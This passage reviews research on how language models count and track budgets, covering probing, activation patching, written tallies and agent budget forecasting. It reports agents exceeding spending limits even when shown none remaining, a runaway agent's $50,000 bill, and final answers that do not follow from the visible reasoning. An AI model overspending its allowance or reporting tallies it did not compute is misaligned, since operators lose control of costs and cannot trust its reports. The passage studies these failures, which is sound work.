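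Counting is still possible in principle. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that transformers can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities in the token counts, for example that the square of the number of failed calls exceeds the number of successful ones. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

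A transformer could also count without averaging, by adding one to a running total in each layer. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that a network with N layers could then count only to about N, or a fixed multiple of N. Most models have only several dozen layers, so those that count several hundred items without writing anything down probably don't add one item per layer.

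Before transformers, language models were often recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal state at each step. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that such a network can update a count at every token, however long the text is. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, introduced in 1997, have a memory cell that can serve as a counter. At each step, the network multiplies the cell's value by a learned factor f and adds a new amount. If f is 1 and the network adds 1 for every item and 0 for everything else, the cell holds the exact count. This counter is fragile: with f = 0.99, it would hold only about 63 after 100 items. Transformers have no such cell. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that transformers with one or two layers struggled to learn step-by-step counting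 that extended to new lengths. Four-layer transformers succeeded, but different kinds of counting required different ways of encoding position.

### Readable counts behind wrong answers

Several groups have found that a probe can read the right count from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong answer. If they are right, the model has counted correctly and fails only when it turns the count into digits.

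In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small Llama and Qwen models a list of ten "apple"s separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also answered 8, while the other two answered correctly. Yet linear probes could recover the length of lists of 3 to 15 words from the activations of all five models, with an R² above 0.99 in most layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

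To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens. A language model's last step is an output head that scores every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the output head to earlier layers, as if the network stopped there. In Llama 1B, the highest-scoring number changed to 8 in the MLP of layer 14 out of 16. The top number changed similarly late in the two other failing models.

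Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correct count. But in Llama 1B, the leading answer before this MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words that he examined. The MLP therefore replaced one wrong answer with another, and the correct count could be read only with the probe. Switching the MLP off didn't produce the right answer for any of the six lengths tested. For lists of 12 and 15 words, it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

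The result for Llama 3B is stronger. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average output on lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. It also counted ten words correctly when they were separated by commas. Both results suggest that the model had a usable count and that its processing of space-separated repeated words interfered with its answer. Each part of the analysis used one prompt per condition, so it is unclear how widely this applies.

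*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found a similar pattern in letter counting. Probes at a word's last token recovered how often a letter occurred in the word with more than 80 per cent accuracy in most layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy was below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information was lost between the two positions. Parts of the last two layers then widened the wrong answer's lead in probability over the right one by about 20 percentage points in total.

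That last measurement used only questions the model got wrong. Qwen usually answers "1" whatever the word is, so on these questions some part of it must push towards "1" and away from the right answer. The measurement shows where this happens, but not that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The probes may also have computed the count themselves from the word's spelling.

The list-counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues has better controls. They trained probes on lists of 3 to 15 common words in seven larger models. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the true length 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled lengths. A probe trained to predict the model's wrong answer from the same activations was right only 40 to 76 per cent of the time, so the true count was easier to read from the activations than the answer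 the model was about to give.

### An output head that reads another direction

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many animals of one kind appeared in a passage that also mentioned others. Probes read counts of 1 to 9 almost perfectly. But the direction along which the count varied was nearly perpendicular to the output head's rows for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). Moving along the count direction therefore hardly changed the score of any digit. The same held in a Mistral and a Pythia model.

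As a test, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 numbers. When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy rose from 14 to 61 per cent on the animal questions and from 58 to 99 per cent on the length of a list. But when the retrained model could write freely, it answered none of the animal questions correctly, partly because it began with words instead of a digit.

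Garcia then left the output head unchanged and used LoRA to train a small addition to the attention weights. When the model wrote freely, it then answered 83 per cent of a mixture of counting and addition questions correctly. Garcia takes this as evidence that attention had been failing to send the count towards the output. However, LoRA training can also teach a model a new way to count. On the animal questions alone, adjusting the MLPs gave 96 per cent accuracy, while adjusting the attention weights gave 64 per cent. The logit lens showed that, after the MLP training, the correct digit was far harder for the output head to read at the last layer. Aligning the count better with the output head is therefore neither the only way to fix the answers nor the most effective.

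A low cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems. Raising a quantity that simply grows with the count can't by itself make "5" score higher than both "4" and "6". The network has to convert that quantity into a choice among digits, so the count direction need not resemble any digit's row.

### Does the model know the count?

There are several reasons to be careful with Garcia's claim that "the model knows the count", and with the similar conclusions other studies draw from probes.

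Estimated counts can have a high R² and still be too rough to enforce a limit. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 50, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 1.4 items. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right number only about 27 per cent of the time. For lists of 3 to 15 items, the same R² leaves a typical error of 0.37, and rounding gives the right number about 82 per cent of the time.

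A probe may also read position instead of count, because the two rise together in a row of identical words. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan separated the two by mixing the items with other symbols. Count and total length varied along nearly perpendicular directions, and a probe could read each. So models represent count separately from position, but the probe got the exact count more often than the model did in only three of the six models tested.

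Probes can fail on lists longer than those they trained on. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its estimates levelled off just below 10, and it was never right. When they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of training, the probe was right more than 70 per cent of the time at that length. The activations let a probe fill a gap between known counts, but not go beyond the largest one, as an ordinary counter could.

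Changing the format can also change which direction in a model's activations represents the count. Garcia found that the count directions for natural-sounding and artificial passages were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. A company that wanted to read violation counts directly from a monitor's activations would have to check its probe on every type of log. The probe's benefit might also be modest. On natural-sounding passages, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 89 per cent of the time without help, and the probe raised this to 96 per cent.

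To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the count inside a model

Dai and Fan did this with rows of identical items in six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They first intervened at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. When they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, toward a higher or lower count, the answer almost never changed, even when the shift was large.

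They then ran each model on a row of a different length and copied its entire last-layer state at that token into the original run. The first token of the answer changed to match the other row in all 20 trials for every model. So the state contained the answer, but not in the part the probe was reading.

Most of the answer lay in the directions that match the output head's rows for numbers. In five of the six models, copying only these directions transferred the other row's answer, and removing them destroyed most answers in all six. This is partly true by construction, because the output head reads these directions. The same directions carried the answer when the model only had to copy a number or look one up, so they carry numerical answers in general rather than store counts.

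This channel behaves more like a set of discrete symbols than a continuous scale. When Dai and Fan gradually blended the states for two different counts, the answer usually switched from one to the other near the halfway point, without passing through the numbers in between. Small disturbances at this stage would mostly not change the answer, but larger ones could change it to a quite different number. The noise in Weber's law, by contrast, produces answers close to the true count.

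The count was spread along the row. When Dai and Fan shifted the activations along the count direction at every item, from the middle layers onwards, the answers of three models moved the same way, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the internal count. The shift had no such effect on the other three models. They also replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length, then let the model process more items. One model continued exactly from the new count in 10 of 13 cases, and two others did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. This is good evidence that these models carry something like a running count from item to item, and that it affects the answer.

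Ait Hou and colleagues had less success using such changes to correct miscounts. Pushing the activations towards the average for the correct count fixed, at best, 28 to 43 per cent of wrong answers on lists with an odd number of items, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, it also reduced accuracy from 100 to 35 per cent on lists that the model had previously counted correctly. Their attempt to weaken a late MLP had also corrected some answers while making others wrong.

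### Accumulation or output?

Many failures on short lists arise at the output. Qwen 2.5 32B has trouble with 11 items but not with 10 or 12, which looks like a bias toward certain answers rather than a lost count. The success with Llama 3B also suggests a problem at the output. Llama 1B is a less certain case because nobody has shown that it can use the count that the probe finds.

When models count letters, they lose some of the information between the word and the end of the prompt, before the output stage. Their tendency to give the same few answers then makes the result worse.

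Models also seem to fail to accumulate the count when rows are long. For rows within the models' capacity, Dai and Fan's best probe in each model gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time. In three of the six models, it was clearly more accurate than the model itself, so output errors occur here too. Just beyond the capacity, no probe was exact more than 11 per cent of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often than the probes. In five models, the estimate from the earliest layer examined still rose, but only by about a third to a half of an item for each item added. The estimate from the last layer fell as the row grew.

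Such results suggest that beyond the capacity, the network often has no exact count left for the output stage to express. But they are not conclusive, because Dai and Fan trained these probes only on rows within the capacity, so the probes might level off on longer rows even if the network were still counting correctly. Bai and Mehrotra did find that a probe could recover high counts even when the answers were wrong. Training new probes on rows beyond the capacity, and testing them on lengths held back from training, would help settle this.

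Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors of exactly 100 can't yet be assigned to either stage, because the researchers have no access to its activations.

The difference affects which fixes could work for an operator. A model can often represent counts as small as three well, so for a rule about three violations, training the model to output the count correctly might be enough, provided it recognises the violations. A tally of 1,000 calls is far beyond any capacity measured so far, and correcting the output would not help if the model no longer represents the exact count.

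## Does writing the count down make it reliable?

Transformers have no memory cell that they can update with each item. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* explains that a written count can serve as one, because each step then needs only the last number and the next item, as when a person counts aloud.

The simplest error model gives every step the same small chance p of a slip, independent of the other steps. The chance that a count of n items contains no slip is then

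(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of a slip on each item is p = 0.001, the chance of making no slips is 61 per cent for 500 items and 37 per cent for 1,000. A count that contains a slip is usually still close. If half the slips add one and half miss one, the error after 500 items has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.001), or about 0.7. An agent counting this way could pace itself well through a budget of 500 calls, but its tally would be off by at least one in more than a third of runs.

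Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps that a model completes without error with probability s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − p).

For an even chance (s = 0.5), n is 69 at a slip rate of 1 per cent, 693 at 0.1 per cent and 6,931 at 0.01 per cent. Small improvements in accuracy therefore let an already accurate model keep a correct written count for much longer, provided the slip rate stays constant.

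### Why reasoning often adds nothing

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using the same rows of identical letters as before. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Half the changes were between a loss of three items and a gain of seven. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

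Sixteen of the reasoning models had run out of output tokens, so Dai and Fan tested them again with four times as many. The median change across all 77 models rose only to one item, though ten of the sixteen still reached no clear limit. The largest gains came from older DeepSeek models, which counted 10 to 15 items without reasoning and at least 70 with it.

Yet reasoning models can do other long tasks in which they update a value at every step. Dai and Fan gave three models a shuffled list of links between words ("w₁ points to w₂") and asked for the number attached to the word at the end of the chain. In a second task, the models applied a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. In a third, they followed a table of rules that moved a simple machine between four states. None of these tests went beyond 320 steps.

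| Longest task handled | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Chain of links | 299 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Running total | at least 320 | at least 320 | 276 |
| Four-state machine | at least 320 | at least 320 | at least 320 |

Claude and GPT handled these tasks at about three times their counting capacities. Gemini did not show this contrast, because it could count to 352 but its running total failed at 276 updates.

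Dai and Fan explain the contrast by whether the model can tie a written value to a specific place in the input. Each link in a chain contains its own words, so the model can name that link in its reasoning and find it again. In a row of identical letters, a model that has just written "212" has nothing it can search for to find the 213th letter.

The models' reasoning supports this account. Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer or no answer. In 247 of them, the model counted its own copy of the row, or a numbered list it had made up, and often stopped at a round number or ran past the true end. One model counted to 1,000 and then labeled this "a simulation of counting to 1000". In 434 of the 697, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Even correct answers could be unrelated to the counting. One model's tally stopped at 93, but its final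 answer was 198, which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the classification may miss steps. Still, an operator who reads a careful tally in a model's reasoning can't assume that the answer came from it.

### Counting records that can be told apart

Reasoning helps much more when the items have names. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 short records in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each record gave a city's score in an invented audit, and the model had to count the records. Across twelve models or pairs of related models, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

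Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. With reasoning, its accuracy on the hidden records rose from 45.3 to 96.5 per cent, while its capacity for identical letters rose only from 25 to 28, as the landmark explanation predicts. But the records task also required finding the records among unrelated text, and reasoning may have helped mainly with that search.

Shan and colleagues also checked whether the model uses what it writes. After Qwen3-8B listed the records, they erased its activations for the original records, and it still gave the right total 97 per cent of the time. When they erased its activations for the list instead, accuracy fell to 1 per cent. In the smaller Gemma model they examined, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in letter counting, where the model goes back over the letters and writes intermediate counts that it uses for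 its final answer.

Written and silent counts also had different error curves. Shan and colleagues fitted the accuracy of written counts with the slip formula plus a constant chance of failure, and the accuracy of silent counts with scalar noise. On counts left out of the fit, the slip formula predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.92, and scalar noise with an R² of 0.83. The researchers didn't compare scalar noise with other kinds of noise, so the fit doesn't test Weber's law.

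The silent counts got worse faster than Weber's law predicts. In essays of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy was 100 per cent for 3 records, 30 per cent for 10 and zero for 20. A Weber fraction of 0.13 would give the observed accuracy for 10 records, but 80 per cent for 3 and 15 per cent for 20.

Writing a list doesn't prevent a model from overlooking a record. With reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B always counted five records correctly in 1,000 tokens of text, but only 43 per cent of the time in 20,000 tokens. If it missed each record independently, it would have to miss about 15 per cent of them to get that result. Reasoning can also make counts less accurate. Given 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 attempts without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the attempts with reasoning, it reached its output limit before answering.

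### Which logs have landmarks?

Written counting suits many logs better than it suits a row of letters, because each log entry has a unique label, such as a timestamp or request number. A reviewer looking for violations can write "entries 14, 88 and 203", return to the last one and continue from there. Another reviewer, human or machine, can check the same three entries. If every call in the log is numbered consecutively, the last number is the total, so nobody has to count the calls.

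Timestamps do not always distinguish one call from the next. The runaway agent with the 50,000-dollar bill made at least four calls a second, so a log that recorded times only to the second would have given several calls the same timestamp. An agent's context window may also leave out times and request numbers, even if the operator's log includes them. When a tool keeps returning the same error message, which is when a limit on retries matters most, the agent sees a series of nearly identical items.

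Dai and Fan's explanation comes from artificial tasks, and applying it to logs is an inference. An operator could test that inference by giving a model the same log with and without entry numbers and asking each time for the number of failed calls.

### Adding landmarks

A model that has to count its own output can write the count down as it goes. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked models to write texts of an exact length, from 1 to 1,000 words. With an ordinary instruction, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9 per cent of the time. When they told it to put a number before each word, counting down from the target, and to stop at zero, the share rose to 94.2 per cent. Dunefsky and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B can track the remaining length of a sentence without writing it down, but with written markers a model only has to read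 the last number and subtract one.

If the slips were independent and the target lengths evenly spread, 94.2 per cent would correspond to about one slip in 8,000 words. An agent could number its tool calls in the same way, though Xie and Lee did not test this.

The markers didn't help every model. GPT-4.1 nano reached the exact length 46 per cent of the time with or without them. The reasoning model o4-mini reached it somewhat more often with markers, but its average error rose from 4 to 48 per cent of the target because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few words. On a set of varied questions, a judge model also rated GPT-4.1's answers almost a point lower when it used markers. Letting it write a free draft first raised the rating from 4.06 to 5.33, but only 66.9 per cent of these answers had the exact length.

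For items in the input, someone else can add the landmarks. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided rows of identical words into groups with vertical bars. They asked the model to write down the size of each group and add the sizes up. For comparison, they also tried the bars and the written steps separately. These are the shares of exact answers for rows of 91 to 100 words:

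| Row and instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No bars, answer only | 24% | 20% |
| No bars, written steps | 26% | 60% |
| Bars, answer only | 11% | 79% |
| Bars, written subtotals | 86% | 91% |

GPT-4o needed both the bars and written subtotals, and without the subtotals, the bars made it less accurate. An experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B may explain this. The silent count starts again at each bar, so a model that answers at once may report the size of one group instead of the total. Among Llama 3 8B's wrong answers for 11 to 30 items, 44 per cent were exactly the size of the largest group. Gemini benefited from the bars even when it was asked only for the answer, probably because it reasons before answering anyway. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics did better on most bar-divided rows without written subtotals.

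Most of the remaining mistakes came from counting the words within each group. GPT-4o always added its subtotals correctly. Its rows had about five groups of 15 to 25 words, so a success rate of 86 per cent means it counted each group correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The slip formula applies here too, with each group as a step.

Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing how many items a model can count reliably. It also requires someone to insert the bars, and a program that can put a bar after every eighth item could count the items itself. Grouping is more useful when the text already has divisions, such as days or pages, or when recognising an item takes judgement.

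### Keeping a running sum

A spending tally requires adding different amounts, so each step can go wrong in more ways. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to the running total. The models answered without reasoning first. Nearly all got the first sum right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

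The models also slipped more often as the task went on, even when Sinha and colleagues marked an update correct if it followed from the previous total, right or wrong. To find out why, they replaced some of the totals in a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors its history contained, the more often the model made a new one at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories but were still affected by errors in them. A slip rate measured in a short test would therefore be too low for a long tally. A slip also stays in the total, so an agent that once records a 5-dollar purchase as 50 will report 45 dollars too much from then on, even if it adds everything else correctly.

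Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not become less accurate after wrong answers, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written steps, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the slip formula, that is about one slip in 540 steps for Gemini, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 10,000 for GPT-5.

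In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-5 could count only 101 identical letters, about a twentieth of the number of items it could add up. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could count 119, almost the same as its limit for sums. The two tests used different standards, since the counting test only required a model to be right more than half the time. Even so, landmarks seem to help only a model that makes few mistakes in the individual steps.

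Dai and Fan's running-total test ended at 320 updates, too early to show how far the 2026 models have advanced beyond GPT-5 at keeping a running total. Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes up to that point, and GPT-5.6 Terra was right 95 per cent of the time.

### Counting by running code

Many models can also write a short program and run it. A program that counts the lines containing "status: failed" won't miscount, whether the file has fifty lines or a million. The limits on counting identical items don't apply, because the program tracks its place by position and doesn't need landmarks.

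The model still has to decide to use a program. Models rarely counted explicitly in Hou and colleagues' tests unless the instructions told them to, and a model that thinks it can see the answer may not write code either. An agent's instructions can require a program for every count, but the agent then has to remember the rule at the right moment. (Software that counts every call automatically doesn't depend on this decision.)

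The program also needs the right data, and a model that types the list into the program can make mistakes copying it. In Dai and Fan's copying test, models had to pass rows of letters to a tool, and when the rows were longer than a little over 400 letters, the copies were wrong without any warning. A program that counted such a copy correctly would still return the wrong total. Dai and Fan recommend giving the tool a reference to the stored data, such as a file name, so that the model doesn't have to copy it.

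Even with the right file, the program counts only what the model set it to count. A search for "failed" would count the line "0 calls failed" and miss a call that ended in "timeout". A programmer can check a few lines and correct the search for failed calls, but to count violations, someone still has to judge which messages broke the rule.

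## Do agents know how much of their budget they have used?

The tests so far have only asked models for a count. An agent with a budget also has to use that count. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 31 of its 50 dollars. It has to know that it has spent 31, forecast that the price comparison will need another 25, and act on the shortfall by narrowing the comparison or asking for more money. Budget awareness consists of all three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. An agent that counts perfectly can still overspend if it expects to need another 10 dollars when it needs 25, or if it forecasts correctly but keeps buying.

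Most studies of budget awareness test whether agents can forecast their usage or act on their budget. These studies put the amount already used in the prompt, so they reveal little about whether the agent could have kept count itself.

### Forecasting the remaining cost

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested forecasting by recording an agent's whole run on a task, with the cost of every turn. For each turn before the last, they showed the same model the record up to that point and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give an interval, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or answer "impossible" to forecast that the task could no longer succeed within the budget. They could then compare each forecast with what the agent spent in the rest of the recorded run.

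The agents worked in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent had 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it had 3,500 tokens to answer questions that take several searches. In SWE-bench, it had up to 160 turns to repair real software. In Warehouse, it ran a simulated electronics distributor with limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Each model made 128 runs in every environment except SWE-bench, where it made 64. Reasoning was off for GPT-5.2 Instant and set low for the other four models, so the models might do better with longer reasoning.

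*BAGEN* tests forecasting and requires little counting, because the prompt included a record of what the model had spent. In Warehouse, it gave the totals so far. In the other environments, it listed the tokens used at each turn, so the model at most had to add them up. Keeping a token tally without this help would be hard, because nothing in a text shows how many tokens it contains.

On runs that succeeded, an interval earned points only if it contained the true remaining cost, R, and a narrow interval earned more than a wide one:

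score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) / R, or zero if this is negative.

If the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens, an interval of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. An interval of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is as wide as the cost itself, and 1,050 to 1,200 scores zero because it misses. The simpler hit rate below ignores width and gives the share of forecasts on successful runs that contained the true cost:

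| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

The prompt asked for intervals that would contain the true figure, but they did so at least 50 per cent of the time in only one of the 20 combinations. Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at predicting their budget use. Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet's intervals were right more often. In SWE-bench, GPT had the best intervals but only the fourth-best success rate.

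### Optimism and late alarms

When the intervals missed, they were too low more often than too high, in all 20 combinations and at every stage of a run. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, which Lin and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Some of the bias may come from models not foreseeing that a run will fail. If a run uses up its whole budget without finishing, any forecast that it would finish with tokens to spare will be too low.

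The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget was used, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some delay is unavoidable. Opus solved 72 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, so "feasible" was the best first guess for any of them. But Qwen solved only 7 per cent of its Sokoban puzzles, and its first-turn forecasts scored about the same as calling every puzzle feasible.

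Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having software end each run as soon as the model first output "impossible". This rule would have saved between 28 per cent (Opus) and 64 per cent (GPT) of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These averages depend heavily on Warehouse, where the researchers defined failure after the runs had finished. The task is to make as much cash as possible, which has no natural pass mark, so they attached targets and limits to each finished run, half of which the run had not met. With GPT's forecasts, the rule saved 91 per cent of the tokens in Warehouse, but about 30 per cent in Sokoban, 20 per cent in SWE-bench and nothing in Search-R1. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. SWE-bench is closer to the work that companies give agents, and there the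 rule saved 7 to 51 per cent, depending on the model, without a false alarm at any of the sampled turns. But all these savings come from recorded runs. In live use, asking for a forecast at every turn would itself use tokens.

Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the intervals. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on a simpler version of Sokoban. Before training, it correctly judged whether the puzzle was still solvable within the budget 25.5 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. After training on correctly answered examples, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The share of its intervals that contained the true cost rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent, but this required a further stage of training with rewards.

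The 47 per cent that the paper's summary presents as a ceiling comes from one puzzle and fairly narrow intervals. When the researchers trained the model to give intervals of 1,000 tokens either side of its estimate, about 90 per cent of them contained the true token count, but an interval that wide is of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. Similar training reached 57 per cent in Search-R1 and 78.5 per cent for dollar costs in Warehouse. The models' learning was mostly specific to the task, and they kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score when they switched to another environment.

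### Forecasts against simple arithmetic

A program can forecast spending without understanding the task, by assuming that the rest of the run will cost as much per turn as the run so far:

forecast = (spent so far / turns so far) × total turns − spent so far.

If an agent has spent 400,000 dollars in 4 of 12 turns, it has averaged 100,000 a turn, so the formula predicts it will spend another 800,000 in the remaining 8. Lin and colleagues report comparing this prediction with the midpoints of the models' intervals only in Warehouse. Warehouse suits the formula because every run lasts the same number of turns, whereas nobody knows in advance how many turns a software repair will take.

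The models forecast storage use better than the formula in most comparisons, especially early in a run. Storage use depends on what the agent has ordered and when it will arrive. The models could get this information from the record, but the formula doesn't use it. For dollar costs, the results were mixed, and the formula often did about as well. An operator whose software already records spending could therefore get a similarly good cost forecast from one line of code, at least for tasks of fixed length.

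### Showing the agent its budget

If agents forecast poorly even when the prompt contains their spending, showing them their budget may not improve what they do. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tests this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. After every tool response, its Budget Tracker adds a short block of text giving the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. Software does the counting, so the experiment tests how agents act on a tally they are given.

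Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of questions, with a budget of 100 calls for each tool. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. Each figure is an average of three runs, and several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but it is unlikely that all nine results would improve by chance.

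The agents' main problem was using too little of the budget. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, no tracker | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30, no tracker | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100, no tracker | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, raising the budget from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed the number of searches. The agent stopped with most of its calls unused because it judged that it had found the answer or was stuck. With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, it did as well as it had with 100 calls and no tracker, at 31 per cent lower cost. Liu and colleagues emphasise this saving, which depends on cutting the budget. Adding the tracker while keeping the budget at 10 raises the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

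It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the numbers. The tracker begins with advice on how to search when the budget is high, medium or low, and every update includes an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. This advice might improve the agent's search even if the figures were somewhat wrong.

Other research systems have since adopted similar displays. In *JET* (2026), an agent that answers questions about software projects sees its used and remaining calls after every step. Its instructions recommend three to five searches at once while at least 70 per cent of the budget remains. When less than 10 per cent remains, they recommend a single minimal search or file view, and only if it is essential.

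*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses a coarser display, which updates only when the agent has spent another tenth of its allowance. After nine tenths, the software sends the agent an instruction to finish. With an allowance of 50 calls, the agent would get a new figure every five calls and have to count up to four in between, which most models can do. In one of the paper's settings, however, the agent delegates work to helpers that each make many calls. The main agent can count the helpers it starts but not the calls they make, so it can't keep an exact tally between updates.

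Commercial developers also offer budget displays, such as the token countdown in Anthropic's task budgets. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a countdown can change how an agent uses its budget. They don't show that a countdown keeps an agent within its limit, because software ended each run as soon as any tool's budget ran out.

### Stated and computed budgets

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, removed that safeguard and recorded how many calls models made without it. They gave six open-weight models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, 500 requests for a paragraph about some person, place or thing. For each request, the model decided whether to pay for a web search. The budget for all 500 requests was $10,000, and the price of a search varied. At $25 per search, for example, the model could afford 400.

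There were two versions of the prompt. Both gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made so far. One also stated how many searches remained. In the other, the model had to work this out:

remaining searches = (10,000 − price × searches made) / price, rounded down.

After 150 searches at 25 dollars, the answer is (10,000 − 3,750) / 25 = 250.

When the prompt stated the remaining number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Wu and colleagues give the call counts only as curves, and describe the models as follows:

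- Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B.
- Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B responded only weakly to the price.
- Gemma 3 27B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B often broke the limit, even at prices above 50 dollars, when they could afford fewer than 200 searches.

When the models had to compute the remainder, all six failed to regulate their searches.

The ranking partly reflects how often each model searches when it has no budget. With no budget in the prompt, GPT-OSS searched for only about 30 per cent of the questions, so it would have kept within any budget of more than about 150 searches without changing its behaviour. Gemma and the Qwen Instruct model searched for at least 90 per cent, so they had to cut far more searches to meet the same budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B is better evidence of restraint than GPT-OSS, because it normally searched for more than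 half of the questions.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures in the computed version to a lack of internal budget tracking. That version comes closer to testing tallying than the other budget studies do, but the models didn't have to count anything, because the prompt supplied the number of searches made. They had to multiply, subtract and divide once each, then act on the result. The example prompt also asks for the decision before the reason, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had nowhere to write out the calculation before deciding. Larger models with reasoning would probably find the arithmetic easy.

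The version that states the remaining budget is more worrying for an operator. By the formula, the prompt showed zero searches left once the money was spent, so any model that overspent did so despite being shown that number. Even with an accurate display, an operator still needs a program that blocks further calls once the budget is spent.

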